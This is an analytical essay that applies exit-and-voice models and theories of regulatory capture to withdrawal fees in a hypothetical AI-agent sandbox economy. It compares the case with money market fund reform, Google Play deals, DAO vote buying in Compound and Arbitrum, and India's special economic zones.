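Suppose that the cost of organising, w, is 0.15 and q_L is 0.2. If the members' exit payoff is also 0.2, they receive 0.2 without organising and 0.35 with it (0.5 minus the cost), so they organise. If their exit payoff rises to 0.6, they receive 0.6 without organising and 0.55 with it (0.7 minus the cost), so they do not organise. The better exit option raises their final payoff from 0.35 to 0.6 and removes their reason to organise.

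Members also have less reason to organise when their leaving would hardly hurt the leaders, because the leaders can then bargain harder. Gehlbach gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly put up with long wage delays. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from workers leaving.

A withdrawal fee acts as an exit tax in this model because it lowers q_C. The fee lets the operator offer deployers worse terms, but it also gives deployers more reason to organise, so a strict withdrawal rule may provoke some of the lobbying against it. The leaders therefore do not always gain from making it harder to leave, although they always gain from making it harder to organise. An operator might loosen its withdrawal rule slightly just to keep deployers from forming a lobby.

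As the value inside grows, a lobbying campaign with a fixed cost becomes cheaper relative to the stakes, which lowers w and encourages lobbying. But leaving also becomes cheaper as a share of holdings, which raises q_C and discourages lobbying. Whether lobbying rises or falls overall depends on how quickly w and q_C change.

Gehlbach assumes that all members are identical and that they organise whenever they would all be better off, so his model leaves out the free-riding that keeps 40,000 small deployers from organising. The model therefore describes one large deployer facing the operator better than it describes all the deployers together. He also suggests a useful extension in which leaders offer different terms to different members. In a sandbox, this would mean private exemptions for the deployers most likely to leave.

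### Whom does an operator have to listen to?

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models what happens after a government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave and receive E, accept the loss, or complain, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. If the citizen complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen then chooses whether to leave or stay. The government gains L from keeping the citizen.

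| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| The citizen accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| The citizen complains and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| The government ignores the complaint and the citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
| The government ignores the complaint and the citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

The last decision determines the earlier ones. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if E is greater than zero. If it is not, the government can ignore the complaint and keep both the benefit and the citizen. If the citizen would leave, the government has to choose between keeping the citizen, which is worth L, and keeping the benefit, which is worth 1, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. A complaint therefore works only when the citizen can credibly leave and the government values the citizen more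 than the benefit it took.

In the sandbox, the threat of leaving helps the largest deployer most. It can credibly threaten to leave once V passes $833 million, and if fees fund the operator's staff budget, it supplies 30% of that budget. The operator depends even more on the small deployers as a group, which together supply 40%, but it can safely ignore them because none of them would gain by leaving. Outsiders have no holdings to withdraw and pay no fees, so only the operator's mandate gives it a reason to listen to them.

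Clark and colleagues also present a version about taxation that fits a withdrawal fee closely. A government raises a tax, and a citizen who moves their money away pays the higher rate one last time before the revenue stops. The government will restore the lower rate if it values next year's revenue at a high enough fraction, δ, of this year's:

δ ≥ 1 − (low rate)/(high rate)

With fees of 5% and 10%, δ has to be at least 0.5 for the operator to lower its fee. When V is $1 billion, the operator can collect $15 million a year from the largest deployer at the lower fee, or $30 million once if it keeps the higher fee and the deployer leaves. An operator that cares about the long run will accept the lower fee, but one that expects to lose its contract next year may prefer the $30 million.

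This assumes that the operator wants fee revenue for its own sake. An operator that wanted only to protect outsiders would depend less on a deployer and could more easily let it leave, because a deployer that has left no longer exposes outsiders to losses from its activity in the sandbox.

### Power that leaves no record

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If the government depends on a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave, it takes nothing, so the citizen never has to complain. Clark and colleagues conclude that the most powerful people may be the least likely to use their voice, and that lobbying records can therefore be misleading.

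Suppose outside losses rise and the operator's staff believe the fee should go up to 12%, but they don't propose it because they think the largest deployer would leave before the change took effect. The deployer has influenced the rule without sending a letter or attending a meeting. A public register of lobbying would show nothing, or might show only complaints from smaller firms.

This also matters for the definition of capture used here, which requires some effort by the group. If the operator gives way to a deployer that could leave but hasn't threatened to, it may fail outsiders without being captured. The case for calling this capture is stronger if the deployer built up its ability to leave partly to gain influence, for example by keeping an idle copy of its systems in a rival venue.

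A deployer with an empty threat to leave can benefit if the operator is unsure what moving would cost it. When V is $600 million, the largest deployer would lose $1.4 million by leaving. But if the operator believed that moving would cost $3 million instead of $5 million, it would expect the deployer to gain $600,000 and might concede. Clark and colleagues find that such uncertainty can help citizens who have no real exit, whereas a government gains nothing from citizens' doubts about whether it needs them. An operator would therefore benefit from knowing its largest deployers' true moving costs, which those deployers have good reason not to disclose.

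### Can people with no exit still be heard?

*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that these models leave out much of what voice can do. They assume that each side wants a larger share of a fixed benefit and that people have already solved the problem of organising. But having no way out can push people to organise, especially after a sudden shock. Governments also often do not know how much harm a policy is causing, and they can learn this from early protests, long before the protesters are strong enough to threaten anyone.

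On this view, governments respond most when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. They respond least in between, when leaving is too hard for most people but the possibility still keeps them from organising.

Small deployers might fit this account if the operator suddenly tightened the rules. Most would ignore a proposal that affected $500 of their $10,000, but a cap that froze all of it would be much harder to ignore. Thousands of them might complain at once, even though none could afford to leave. An operator that had underestimated the damage would have good reason to listen, even if it didn't fear losing them.

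Outsiders cannot leave either, but they are less likely to face a sudden shock they can trace to the withdrawal rule. Being unable to leave is unlikely to make people organise if they do not know what they are trapped in.

### How firms helped end capital controls

Capital controls provide some evidence on whether firms that can leave get looser rules. Goodman and Pauly (1993), in *The Obsolescence of Capital Controls?*, compared Japan, Germany, Italy and France to examine why rich countries gave up limits on short-term movements of money between the late 1970s and the early 1990s.

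They attribute the change mainly to the growth of international financial markets and multinational business, and reject explanations based on ideology or shifts in political power. Banks and large firms could increasingly evade the controls or move their activities abroad, or threaten to do so. The controls therefore achieved less and cost more, until governments decided they were not worth keeping.

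Large firms had options that most people lacked. Japanese companies' overseas bond activity rose from about ¥807 billion in 1980 to ¥5.3 trillion in 1988. While France's Socialist government was nationalising companies in the early 1980s, the head of the financial group Paribas tried to sell majority control to investors in Switzerland and Luxembourg. By contrast, the Italian authorities arrested the archbishop of Brescia in 1985 as he tried to fly out of Milan with $20,000 worth of lire for a Christmas mission in Africa.

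Goodman and Pauly add that the burden of capital controls falls most heavily on whatever cannot move. Workers might therefore bear the burden of controls partly meant to help them. Small deployers could face a similar burden if large ones found ways around a withdrawal rule and the operator raised everyone else's fee to make up the difference.

This is good evidence that exit options can weaken a boundary without firms having to win an argument for removing it. It does not show how often this happens, because all four countries ended up removing their controls. Other pressures also contributed: the US government claimed credit for some of Japan's reforms, and Goodman and Pauly say the effect of foreign pressure is hard to judge. Governments can also close a boundary again, as Malaysia did in 1998.

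Japan relaxed its protections in stages. It kept requirements to notify the authorities of some transactions and made capital outflows go through designated institutions. An operator could likewise lower its fee but keep its delays and approvals, so one concession need not remove every control at the boundary.

### What happens after the first concession?

Suppose the operator halves the fee when V is $1 billion. The table shows what each deployer would then gain or lose by moving to the rival venue, with the same moving costs as before.

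| | With a 10% fee | With a 5% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deployer | gains $1 million | gains $16 million |
| Second deployer | loses $1 million | gains $9 million |
| Third deployer | loses $3 million | gains $2 million |
| Each small deployer | loses $1,800 | loses $1,300 |

Before the concession, only the largest deployer could credibly threaten to leave. Afterwards all three can, while the small deployers still cannot.

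One prediction is that a concession meant to keep the large deployers strengthens their next demand. If they ask for a 2% fee, the operator now has three threats to worry about. The deployers have also learned that the operator gives way under pressure, which they may not have known before. The first concession could then lead to others, each making the next harder to refuse.

The rival prediction is that easier exit weakens voice. In Gehlbach's model, members with a better exit option gain less by organising. Hirschman argues that the most dissatisfied may leave, and cites evidence from Italy before the First World War that emigration and the socialist vote moved in opposite directions. If the largest deployer took its $300 million elsewhere, the remaining firms would lose the firm most able to pay for a campaign.

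The rules could keep loosening even if there were less voice. Hirschman notes that many European states extended the vote while large numbers of people were emigrating, and suggests that this may have felt safer once some of the discontented had left. An operator that no longer faced an organised lobby might similarly relax its rules further without being asked.

Both predictions could be right at different levels of exit. Gehlbach cites Pfaff and Kim's research on East Germany, which found that protest increased with emigration where few people were leaving, but decreased with it where many were. A few departures may show those who remain that the authorities are weak, while many departures remove the people who would have protested. Similarly, a sandbox operator might face a stronger second demand after a few firms leave, but no third demand after many leave, because the firms that would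 have made it are gone.

To tell the predictions apart, one would need to track lobbying, the rules and deployers' holdings together.

| After the first concession | Requests from large deployers | Withdrawal rule | Large deployers' holdings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit strengthens the next demand | More | Loosens further | Mostly stay |
| Critics leave and voice drains away | Fewer | May stay the same | Fall |
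| The operator gives way before anyone asks | Fewer | Loosens further | Mostly stay |

A fall in lobbying could mean that the large deployers had left or that they no longer needed to lobby. Data on each firm's holdings would help to distinguish the two. The data should include the firm's business in other venues, since a deployer that sends all its new agents elsewhere may keep its old holdings inside for years.

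Even this would not prove that cheaper exit caused the change. V might have grown at the same time, which makes lobbying more worthwhile whatever the fee. The opening of a rival venue would be a better test, because it makes exit more attractive without any concession from the operator. If large deployers then made more requests and had a larger share of them granted, especially firms whose business was easy to move, that would support the first prediction. If those firms made fewer requests and moved their business, that would support the second.

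An operator could also compare two concessions of equal value. It could halve the 10% withdrawal fee for one group of deployers, and keep the full fee for a second group but pay them a matching rebate a year later if they were still active inside. Only the first group would find it cheaper to leave. If that group then made stronger demands than the second, cheaper exit would be the likely reason. If both groups became equally demanding, they would more likely have learned from their success in winning concessions.

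## Has this happened in comparable enclosed economies?

Nobody can yet run these tests on an agent sandbox, but people have fought over similar rules elsewhere. Four such disputes each involved a different kind of rule-setter: a public agency, a company, a vote of token holders and a national government. The dispute over American money market funds is the closest comparison, because it was about how quickly investors could withdraw their money.

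### Money market funds: a public agency

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to companies, banks and governments. Investors use it much like a bank account, because they can normally redeem their shares for exactly $1 each on any working day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, let them round the price to $1 as long as the assets behind each share were worth at least $0.995, as its chairman told the Senate (Schapiro, *Testimony on “Perspectives on Money Market Mutual Fund Reforms”*, 2012).

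Rounding gives investors a reason to leave first. In Schapiro's example, two investors own 500 shares each and the fund loses 0.25% of its value. If one of them redeems everything at $1 a share, the other bears the whole loss, which is now 0.5% of what remains in the fund. Institutions, which have the resources to watch a fund closely, tend to leave first, so a rush to withdraw shifts losses from large investors to small ones.

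When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the $62 billion Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of the bank's debt. Investors asked for about $40 billion back in two days, and the fund cut its share price below $1. Investors took roughly $300 billion out of similar funds that week. This also hurt people who had never invested in the funds, because companies and cities that relied on them for short-term loans struggled to borrow. The run ended only when the Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares.

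By 2012 the SEC's staff had a plan to make runs on money market funds less likely. Each fund would either let its share price move with the market or keep a $1 price and adopt new protections. *SEC Statement on Money Market Fund Reforms* (Baris, Ireland and Howes, 2012) described those protections as a capital buffer of less than 1% of the fund's assets and a rule holding back 3% of an investor's account.

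*Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of senior US regulators, described how a holdback could work. Investors could redeem most of their account at once but would wait 30 days for 3% of the amount by which their highest balance in the previous month exceeded $100,000. Accounts below $100,000 were exempt. Someone redeeming a $10.1 million account would get $9.8 million immediately and the remaining $300,000 a month later. If the fund's losses used up its buffer in the meantime, the money held back from investors who had recently redeemed would absorb the next losses.

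The firms that managed the funds feared losing customers. Federated Investors earned 47% of its revenue from money market assets, according to InvestmentNews' *Schapiro raises the white flag on money funds* (2012), and its chief executive described the SEC's two options as death "by hanging or by bullet". Fidelity, which managed more of these assets but depended on them less, also warned that reform would destroy the industry. Olson's theory suggests looking first at the firm with the largest share. Federated's prominence suggests looking at dependence too, since a deployer with all its business in one sandbox might lobby harder than a bigger firm with other sources of income.

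Treasury & Risk's *Money funds step up lobbying* (2012) reported that the ten biggest money fund managers and their trade group, the Investment Company Institute, disclosed $16.7 million of lobbying in 2010, $31.6 million in 2011 and $16 million in the first half of 2012. These totals come from filings that mention money market funds, so they may include spending on other subjects. Even so, the 2011 figure is only about $13 for every $1 million in the funds. This fits the assumption that lobbying costs do not grow in proportion to the value at stake, though one industry is not enough evidence to establish it.

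The campaign used most of the channels through which a sandbox operator might come under pressure:

- Luis Aguilar, one of the five SEC commissioners, met fund companies and other opponents of new rules 11 times in eight months.
- The Institute spent $3 million to $4 million preparing an alternative, a bank that would lend to funds in a crisis. Regulators rejected it because it would have needed access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
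- It paid a public relations firm $300,000 to $400,000 to stir up opposition among corporate treasurers and local officials. Both this figure and the cost of the alternative plan come from one unnamed person.
- It also paid for a survey in which most treasurers said they would use the funds less, or not at all, if the plan went through.
- The US Chamber of Commerce bought more than 30 advertising spaces in the metro station that many SEC employees used.

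The industry's customers also lobbied against new rules. Schoeff and Goff (2012), in *Big business to SEC*, reported that several large corporations had urged the SEC to leave the funds alone, because new rules would make it harder for the companies to raise money. Their support helped the industry because it made opposition to the rules look like more than an industry defending its fees.

On 22 August 2012, Schapiro gave up on the plan because three of the five commissioners would not support it. Without their support, the SEC could not publish it for comment, as she explained in *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). Federated's shares rose 4.5% the next day, according to InvestmentNews' *Money fund reform isn't a dead issue, despite SEC retreat*.

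The evidence that this was capture is mixed. Aguilar in effect cast the deciding vote and had worked for the fund manager Invesco for 11 years, a connection that Euromoney's *Regulation* mentioned when it described the outcome as a big win for the industry. But Aguilar gave a credible reason in *Commissioner Aguilar Responds to Chairman’s Statement on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), objecting to regulating one part of a market that included many lightly regulated pools of cash. The Oversight Council also accepted that stricter rules could push investors towards other products.

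The other two opponents, Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher, said they had considered the changes carefully and found them unsupported (*Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform*, 2012). The record is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with honest disagreement among commissioners whom the industry did not need to persuade. The record also covers only one decision, while capture means a steady shift.

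The resistance came mainly from other officials. The Treasury secretary and two presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks backed Schapiro. The Systemic Risk Council (2012), chaired by the former bank regulator Sheila Bair, urged the Oversight Council to act. That November the Oversight Council proposed its own reforms. If it had finalized them, the SEC would have had 90 days to adopt something similar or explain in writing why not. The plan's defeat at the SEC had not ended the matter, because the Oversight Council had its own mandate and some power to reopen it.

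### From a holdback to gates, and from gates to fees

In July 2014 the SEC (2014) adopted a compromise. It required institutional prime funds, which served institutions and lent mainly to companies and banks, to let their share price float. The SEC dropped the holdback. Instead, if the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on redemptions or suspend them for up to ten business days (a "gate"). Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise.

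This was closer to what managers had wanted. Euromoney reported in 2012 that they much preferred restrictions that applied only in a crisis, and that BlackRock, a large asset manager, favoured gates. The final rule was also gentler in some ways than the SEC's first draft, which allowed gates of up to 30 days and required a 2% fee once liquid assets fell below 15%, according to IAS Plus' *SEC adopts money market fund reforms*. But the final rule also included the floating price, one of the two options the industry had fought in 2012.

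The gates failed in March 2020, when investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from publicly offered institutional prime funds in two weeks as the pandemic spread. No fund had imposed a fee or a gate, but the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) concluded that the possibility of one had encouraged investors to leave, especially as funds' liquid assets, which anyone could track on their websites, fell toward the 30% threshold. To stay above the threshold, managers also avoided using the liquid assets they had kept for such an emergency. Fear of the pandemic would have caused withdrawals anyway, and some funds with plenty of liquid assets also had heavy redemptions. But the Oversight Council had raised the same worry about gates in 2012.

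The SEC (2023) abolished these gates. Institutional prime funds and their tax-exempt equivalents must now charge departing investors a fee when net redemptions exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial. The Investment Company Institute, an industry lobby, had supported removing the gates, as had the CFA Institute, a body of investment professionals. Federated, by then called Federated Hermes, wanted boards to keep the power to use them. The lobby got the gates removed, but good evidence supported the change, so this looks more like consultation than capture.

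The episode suggests that a freeze in a sandbox may be dangerous if everyone can see it coming. If the operator announces that it will stop all withdrawals when the reserve falls below 30% of its target, deployers who see the reserve at 35% have good reason to withdraw that day. The largest deployers are the most likely to be watching.

The comparison fails because fund managers mostly look after other people's money, whereas deployers would be lobbying over their own earnings. The managers earn fees on what stays in the fund, and they opposed the holdback because it would make the fund less attractive to join. They also had an easier task, since three votes were enough to block a new rule. A deployer that wants to halve an existing fee has to get the operator to act.

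### Google Play: a company

Google typically took a 30% commission on what users paid inside Android apps from its Play Store. For a game developer, this works somewhat like a withdrawal fee, since Google keeps a share of the earnings before passing on the rest. But developers could leave the store, because Android users can also install apps from elsewhere (sideloading).

Google worried that other developers might copy Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, by distributing their apps outside the Play Store. According to Wikipedia's *Epic Games v. Google*, evidence from Epic's later lawsuit indicated that widespread sideloading of popular apps could cost Google $2 billion a year in revenue. Google responded in part with "Project Hug", spending hundreds of millions of dollars to keep about twenty publishers' games in the Play Store.

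These deals gave nothing to the many developers that had no realistic way to leave, whereas a lower commission for everyone would have helped them too. Google identified the publishers whose departure would hurt it most and approached them with an offer, so they did not need to form a lobby or perhaps even to ask. This resembles Clark, Golder and Golder's account of people so powerful that they never have to complain.

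In 2020 Epic added its own payment system to *Fortnite*, which avoided Google's commission. Google removed the game from its store and Epic sued, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails*. A jury found that Google had broken competition law, and in July 2025 an appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). The court also upheld an order that stopped Google from rewarding developers for favouring its store and from requiring them to use its payment system, according to *Epic Games’ Ninth Circuit Win Affirming Antitrust Trial Victory and Permanent Injunction* (2025) by Cravath, the law firm that represented Epic.

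Epic's lawsuit therefore produced something close to a collective good. Any developer could choose another payment system, but Epic had borne the cost and risk of suing. Olson would expect a group member with enough at stake to do this, and Epic had another reason to sue because it runs its own app store.

None of this was capture in the sense used here, because the commission was Google's revenue, not a protection for outsiders. The case is most useful as evidence about secrecy. The details of Project Hug became public because a wealthy rival sued Google, and most private deals probably never face that scrutiny.

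### Compound and Arbitrum: votes of token holders

Compound is a blockchain lending service. Owners of its COMP token vote on its rules and treasury spending, with one vote per token. In May 2024 a large holder known as Humpy, who led a group called the Golden Boys, proposed that the treasury put 92,000 COMP into goldCOMP, an investment product the group had designed. The proposal failed because of concerns about who would control the money and what safeguards there were, according to CryptoSlate's *Compound Finance faces scrutiny over $24 million treasury allocation*.

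A second attempt in mid-July lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530 (*Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, on the voting site Tally, 2024). Less than two weeks later the group won with Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, and passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. The vote ran from late on a Thursday to a Sunday.

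Opposition had grown slightly, but support had risen almost sixfold. The Block reports that Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked the group's proposals to several accounts that had been buying up COMP. If the group bought all its additional votes at $48 a token, it would have needed about $27 million, which is more than the proposal was worth. But it could sell the tokens afterwards. A firm that buys votes may therefore lose only what the tokens fall in price, whereas it could not recover $2 million spent on lobbyists.

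Low turnout also helped. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, and because the supply of COMP is capped at 10 million, less than 7% of the total was enough to win. Reports differ on how much of the treasury was at stake. The Block says 5%, while Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* says a quarter. The lower figure may be a mistake, because the 499,000 COMP at stake is 5% of all COMP, including tokens outside the treasury.

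The Golden Boys presented the transfer as a one-year investment in a product that would let COMP holders earn a return (Tally), but their opponents saw it as an attack. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reported that, by some estimates, the transfer would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes. If so, the narrow win could have made later votes easier to win.

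Other participants quickly proposed ways to delay or cancel votes that had already passed, and within two days the two sides had settled. The Golden Boys dropped Proposal 289. In return, *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* (Haig) reports, Compound agreed to distribute 30% of its reserves to people who "stake" COMP, or lock up their tokens for a time. Compound's voters, not the Golden Boys, would control the new scheme, and the price of COMP rose 5.6% on the news (CoinDesk, 2024). The group had first sought money for its own product, but the settlement would benefit every holder who staked. Its members would still gain more than most if, as seems likely, the payments depend on how much each person stakes.

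Votes can be even cheaper to rent. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its ARB token elect some of the people who oversee it. A service called LobbyFi collects voting power from holders and sells the use of it in individual votes. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported that in 2025 a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, to direct the votes of 19.3 million ARB worth over $6.5 million. The price was about 0.15% of the tokens' value.

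The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for an oversight committee. The votes lifted the candidate into the top five, but only three seats were open, according to a post in the Arbitrum forum thread *DAO Discussion*. LobbyFi had argued in another thread, *OpCo*, that the sale was safe because the Arbitrum Foundation had already approved every candidate. In a later election for the network's Security Council, a group called blockful bought votes through LobbyFi to demonstrate the weakness (*Governance Security*).

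Some participants would rather tolerate such sales than ban them, because everyone could see who had bought the votes and for whom, whereas a ban might push the same deals into private. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* (Colebrander and Nave) adds that supporters see the market as a way to bring passive holders' votes into use. Access to those votes also makes the market attractive to a large firm.

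Suppose that deployers in the running example vote in proportion to their holdings, V is $1 billion, and the largest deployer wants a private exemption that the second and third largest oppose. It has 30% of the votes and needs just over another 20%, which it could rent from small deployers. At the Arbitrum price, the votes attached to $200 million would cost about $310,000, and the exemption would save the deployer $15 million a year. The price would probably rise if the rivals bid too. But a small deployer with $10,000 in the economy would lose almost nothing by renting out its vote, because that vote would never have changed the outcome.

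Neither case involved a withdrawal rule or a reserve for outsiders. Compound's voters were arguing about their own treasury, so the people who stood to lose had votes, whereas people outside a sandbox might not.

### India's special economic zones: a national government

A special economic zone is an area of a country with its own tax and customs rules. Firms in India's zones can import materials duty-free, and the government expects them mainly to export. If they sell to the rest of India, the government treats the goods as imports and charges customs duty (Ministry of Finance's *CBIC introduces one-time relief measure for eligible units in SEZs*). This is the only one of the four cases in which a government charges a fee at a physical boundary.

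Firms in the zones had long asked for cheaper access to the home market, and the request became more urgent when weak demand abroad left them with goods they could not export, according to the news agency PTI. They argued, among other things, that they should pay duty only on the materials they had imported duty-free, as India Shipping News' *Made in India, but taxed like an import* explains. If a machine sold for 100 rupees contained 40 rupees' worth of such materials, the firm would pay duty on 40 rupees rather than 100.

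A bill to replace the zones law would have gone further, but it stalled. The finance ministry opposed several of its main provisions, including a 15% corporate tax rate until 2032, according to Business Standard's *Finance ministry rejects 15% benign corporate tax in DESH Bill*.

On 1 April 2026 the government granted a narrower concession, with these terms:

- It lasts one year, until 31 March 2027.
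- Duty on eligible goods falls to between 6.5% and 20%, according to Business Today's *Concessional customs duty to SEZs for sales to domestic areas is a one-time, time-bound scheme* (2026). Food and petroleum products do not qualify.
- A firm can sell at these rates only up to 30% of its best annual exports in the previous three years, so one that exported $10 million of goods in its best year could sell $3 million.
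- The firm must add at least 20% to the value of the goods.
- It must have been operating by 31 March 2025 (PIB's *CBIC introduces one-time relief measure for eligible units in SEZs*, 2026).

Within about a week, the zones asked for three years of duty relief and a 50% cap on domestic sales. According to The Economic Times' *SEZs seek duty relief for three years, higher domestic sales limit*, they complained that 80% of their domestic sales would get no reduction and another 13% would get only 1%. On those figures, only about 7% of sales would get a larger reduction. The first concession quickly led to a second demand, though the firms may have asked again because the first one gave them so little.

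The cut-off date kept newcomers from sharing the benefit, which Stigler would expect established firms to want. But nothing indicates that those firms asked for the date. The government also had a good reason of its own to set one, because without it firms might have moved into a zone just to get the lower duty.

Of the four cases, this one is the weakest evidence about lobbying. Firms' requests are on record, but not what they spent or whom they met. The government attributed the concession to disruption in global trade, and the timing supports this, since the government had resisted similar requests for years. The zones contain many firms, and India Shipping News' *Government notifies Conditional Concessional Customs Duty for SEZ to Domestic Tariff Area* estimated that about 1,200 would benefit, so this case shows no sign of three large firms dominating the rest.

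People outside the boundary also differ in what they know. Indian manufacturers who compete with goods from the zones know what a lower duty would cost them, and the government said it had left out sensitive sectors to protect domestic industry. People outside a sandbox would often not know how a similar change would affect them.

### General rules or private deals?

| | What the large firms or holders wanted | Did a threat to leave matter? | Who resisted |
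|---|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | To stop a general restriction | Probably, but the threat came from the managers' customers | The SEC's chairman, the Treasury, central bankers and the Oversight Council |
| Google Play | Private deals for about twenty publishers, but a general change for Epic | Yes | Epic, through the courts |
| Compound | Treasury money for the bloc's own product, then a benefit for all who staked | No | Other large voters |
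| India's zones | A general loosening for firms in the zones | No clear sign of one | The finance ministry |

Large players did not consistently prefer private deals. Fund managers had little choice, because the SEC's plan applied to whole classes of funds and there was no obvious way to exempt one company. Google could treat each developer differently, and it did. This supports the prediction that firms will seek exemptions where the operator has discretion and general changes where it does not. The Compound case complicates the prediction, because a bloc that had already won money for its own product gave up the money for a benefit it had to share, though only after other voters had started looking for ways to cancel the award.

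The threat to leave mattered most where the rule-setter would lose money. Google stood to lose commission, so it paid. The SEC does not depend on fund managers' fees, but the survey of treasurers gave it another reason to hesitate, which was that the plan might shrink an industry that companies and cities relied on for loans. The survey is weak evidence of what treasurers would have done, because the industry paid for it and people can easily say they will leave. In Compound, the bloc gained power by buying tokens rather than by threatening to leave, if the allegations about its purchases are right.

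In all four cases, most of the resistance came from officials with a different mandate, a wealthy rival or voters with large holdings of their own, rather than from scattered individuals. Olson would predict this, although journalists and courts may also record organised opponents more reliably than unorganised ones.

The four cases cannot show how common capture is. They were chosen because they resemble a sandbox, and each left a public record because somebody resisted. Operators that quietly refuse or grant a bad request rarely make the news.

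## How often do concentrated interests get their way?

To learn how often organised firms win, researchers have to choose disputes before they know the outcomes, or collect every dispute of a certain kind. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and he made an early attempt at such a study with two kinds of US state law.

### Stigler's own tests

The first test concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Stigler predicted that if organised interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed mainly for short trips. He also predicted that states with better roads would have higher limits, and all three predictions held.

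The third prediction would also hold if states were simply protecting weak roads from damage. Stigler conceded that cause and effect could run either way, since a state that would benefit more from trucks had more reason to build good roads.

The second test concerned occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. Stigler expected a state to license an occupation earlier if its members made up more of the workforce, and so had more votes, or if more of them lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. Every statistically significant result matched his predictions, but more than half of the results were not significant, and Stigler called them "not robust". The data were also crude. For example, Stigler used the number of barbers in each state in 1930, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910.

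Stigler then compared licensed occupations with unlicensed ones. Neither an occupation's size nor its concentration in cities was related to licensing. Members of licensed occupations earned more, and fewer of them worked for businesses, which have a reason to oppose licences that raise wages. Stigler claimed only "a modicum of additional support" for the theory.

In a ProMarket piece for the article's fiftieth anniversary, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese objected most to the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". During the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished many of the rules that had protected established trucking companies, airlines and telephone companies from competition. It also introduced extensive consumer and environmental regulation, which the theory does not easily explain.

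Carrigan and Coglianese (2016), in *Capturing Regulatory Reality*, add that Stigler never ruled out the older view that regulation serves the public. But Coglianese does not think business is weak, and notes that Congress has passed very little environmental legislation since the 1970s.

### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied what lobbyists ordinarily work on, rather than the scandals that make the news. They drew organisations at random from US lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates that clinical social workers could charge in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four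 years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most attempts to change a policy failed, and money did little to predict which ones would succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into one side. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues where the researchers could make the comparison, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so on 47%. According to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

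One of the failures was a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies paid for the campaign and recruited nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and nobody organised against them. The House of Representatives passed a repeal bill in May 2000 with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities, and by the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut had gone.

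Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons why money predicted so little. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, as the telephone companies and consumer groups did, so they win or lose together. Well-funded campaigns also tend to attract well-funded opponents, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources between the sides.

On 12 of those 19 issues the richer side wanted change, and change happened on five. On the other seven the richer side defended existing policy and succeeded on six. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthy side tends to win when the gap is large. Their figures support this for defenders, but five out of 12 is about the same rate of change as for all 98 issues. In a statistical model that allowed for other influences, having more money than opponents went with more success for both defenders and challengers. Between sides with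 a much smaller relative advantage than most and sides with a much larger one, the estimated chance of success after two years rose from 76% to 94% for defenders and from 17% to 32% for challengers. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers.

This is a reason to doubt that a large deployer could get the fee it wanted simply by outspending everyone else. But outsiders in a sandbox probably wouldn't organise a rival campaign, so the dispute might look more like the 19 unequal issues than the other 79. Baumgartner and colleagues also warn that they probably undercounted narrow regulatory matters, which companies often leave to lawyers and engineers who don't register as lobbyists. A change to the formula for a reserve fund would be one of these matters.

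Existing policy already reflects earlier victories, so a 50% success rate does not mean that the two sides are equally powerful. Year after year, banks in the United States earned fees on student loans that the government guaranteed. To keep this arrangement, they only had to prevent students from changing it.

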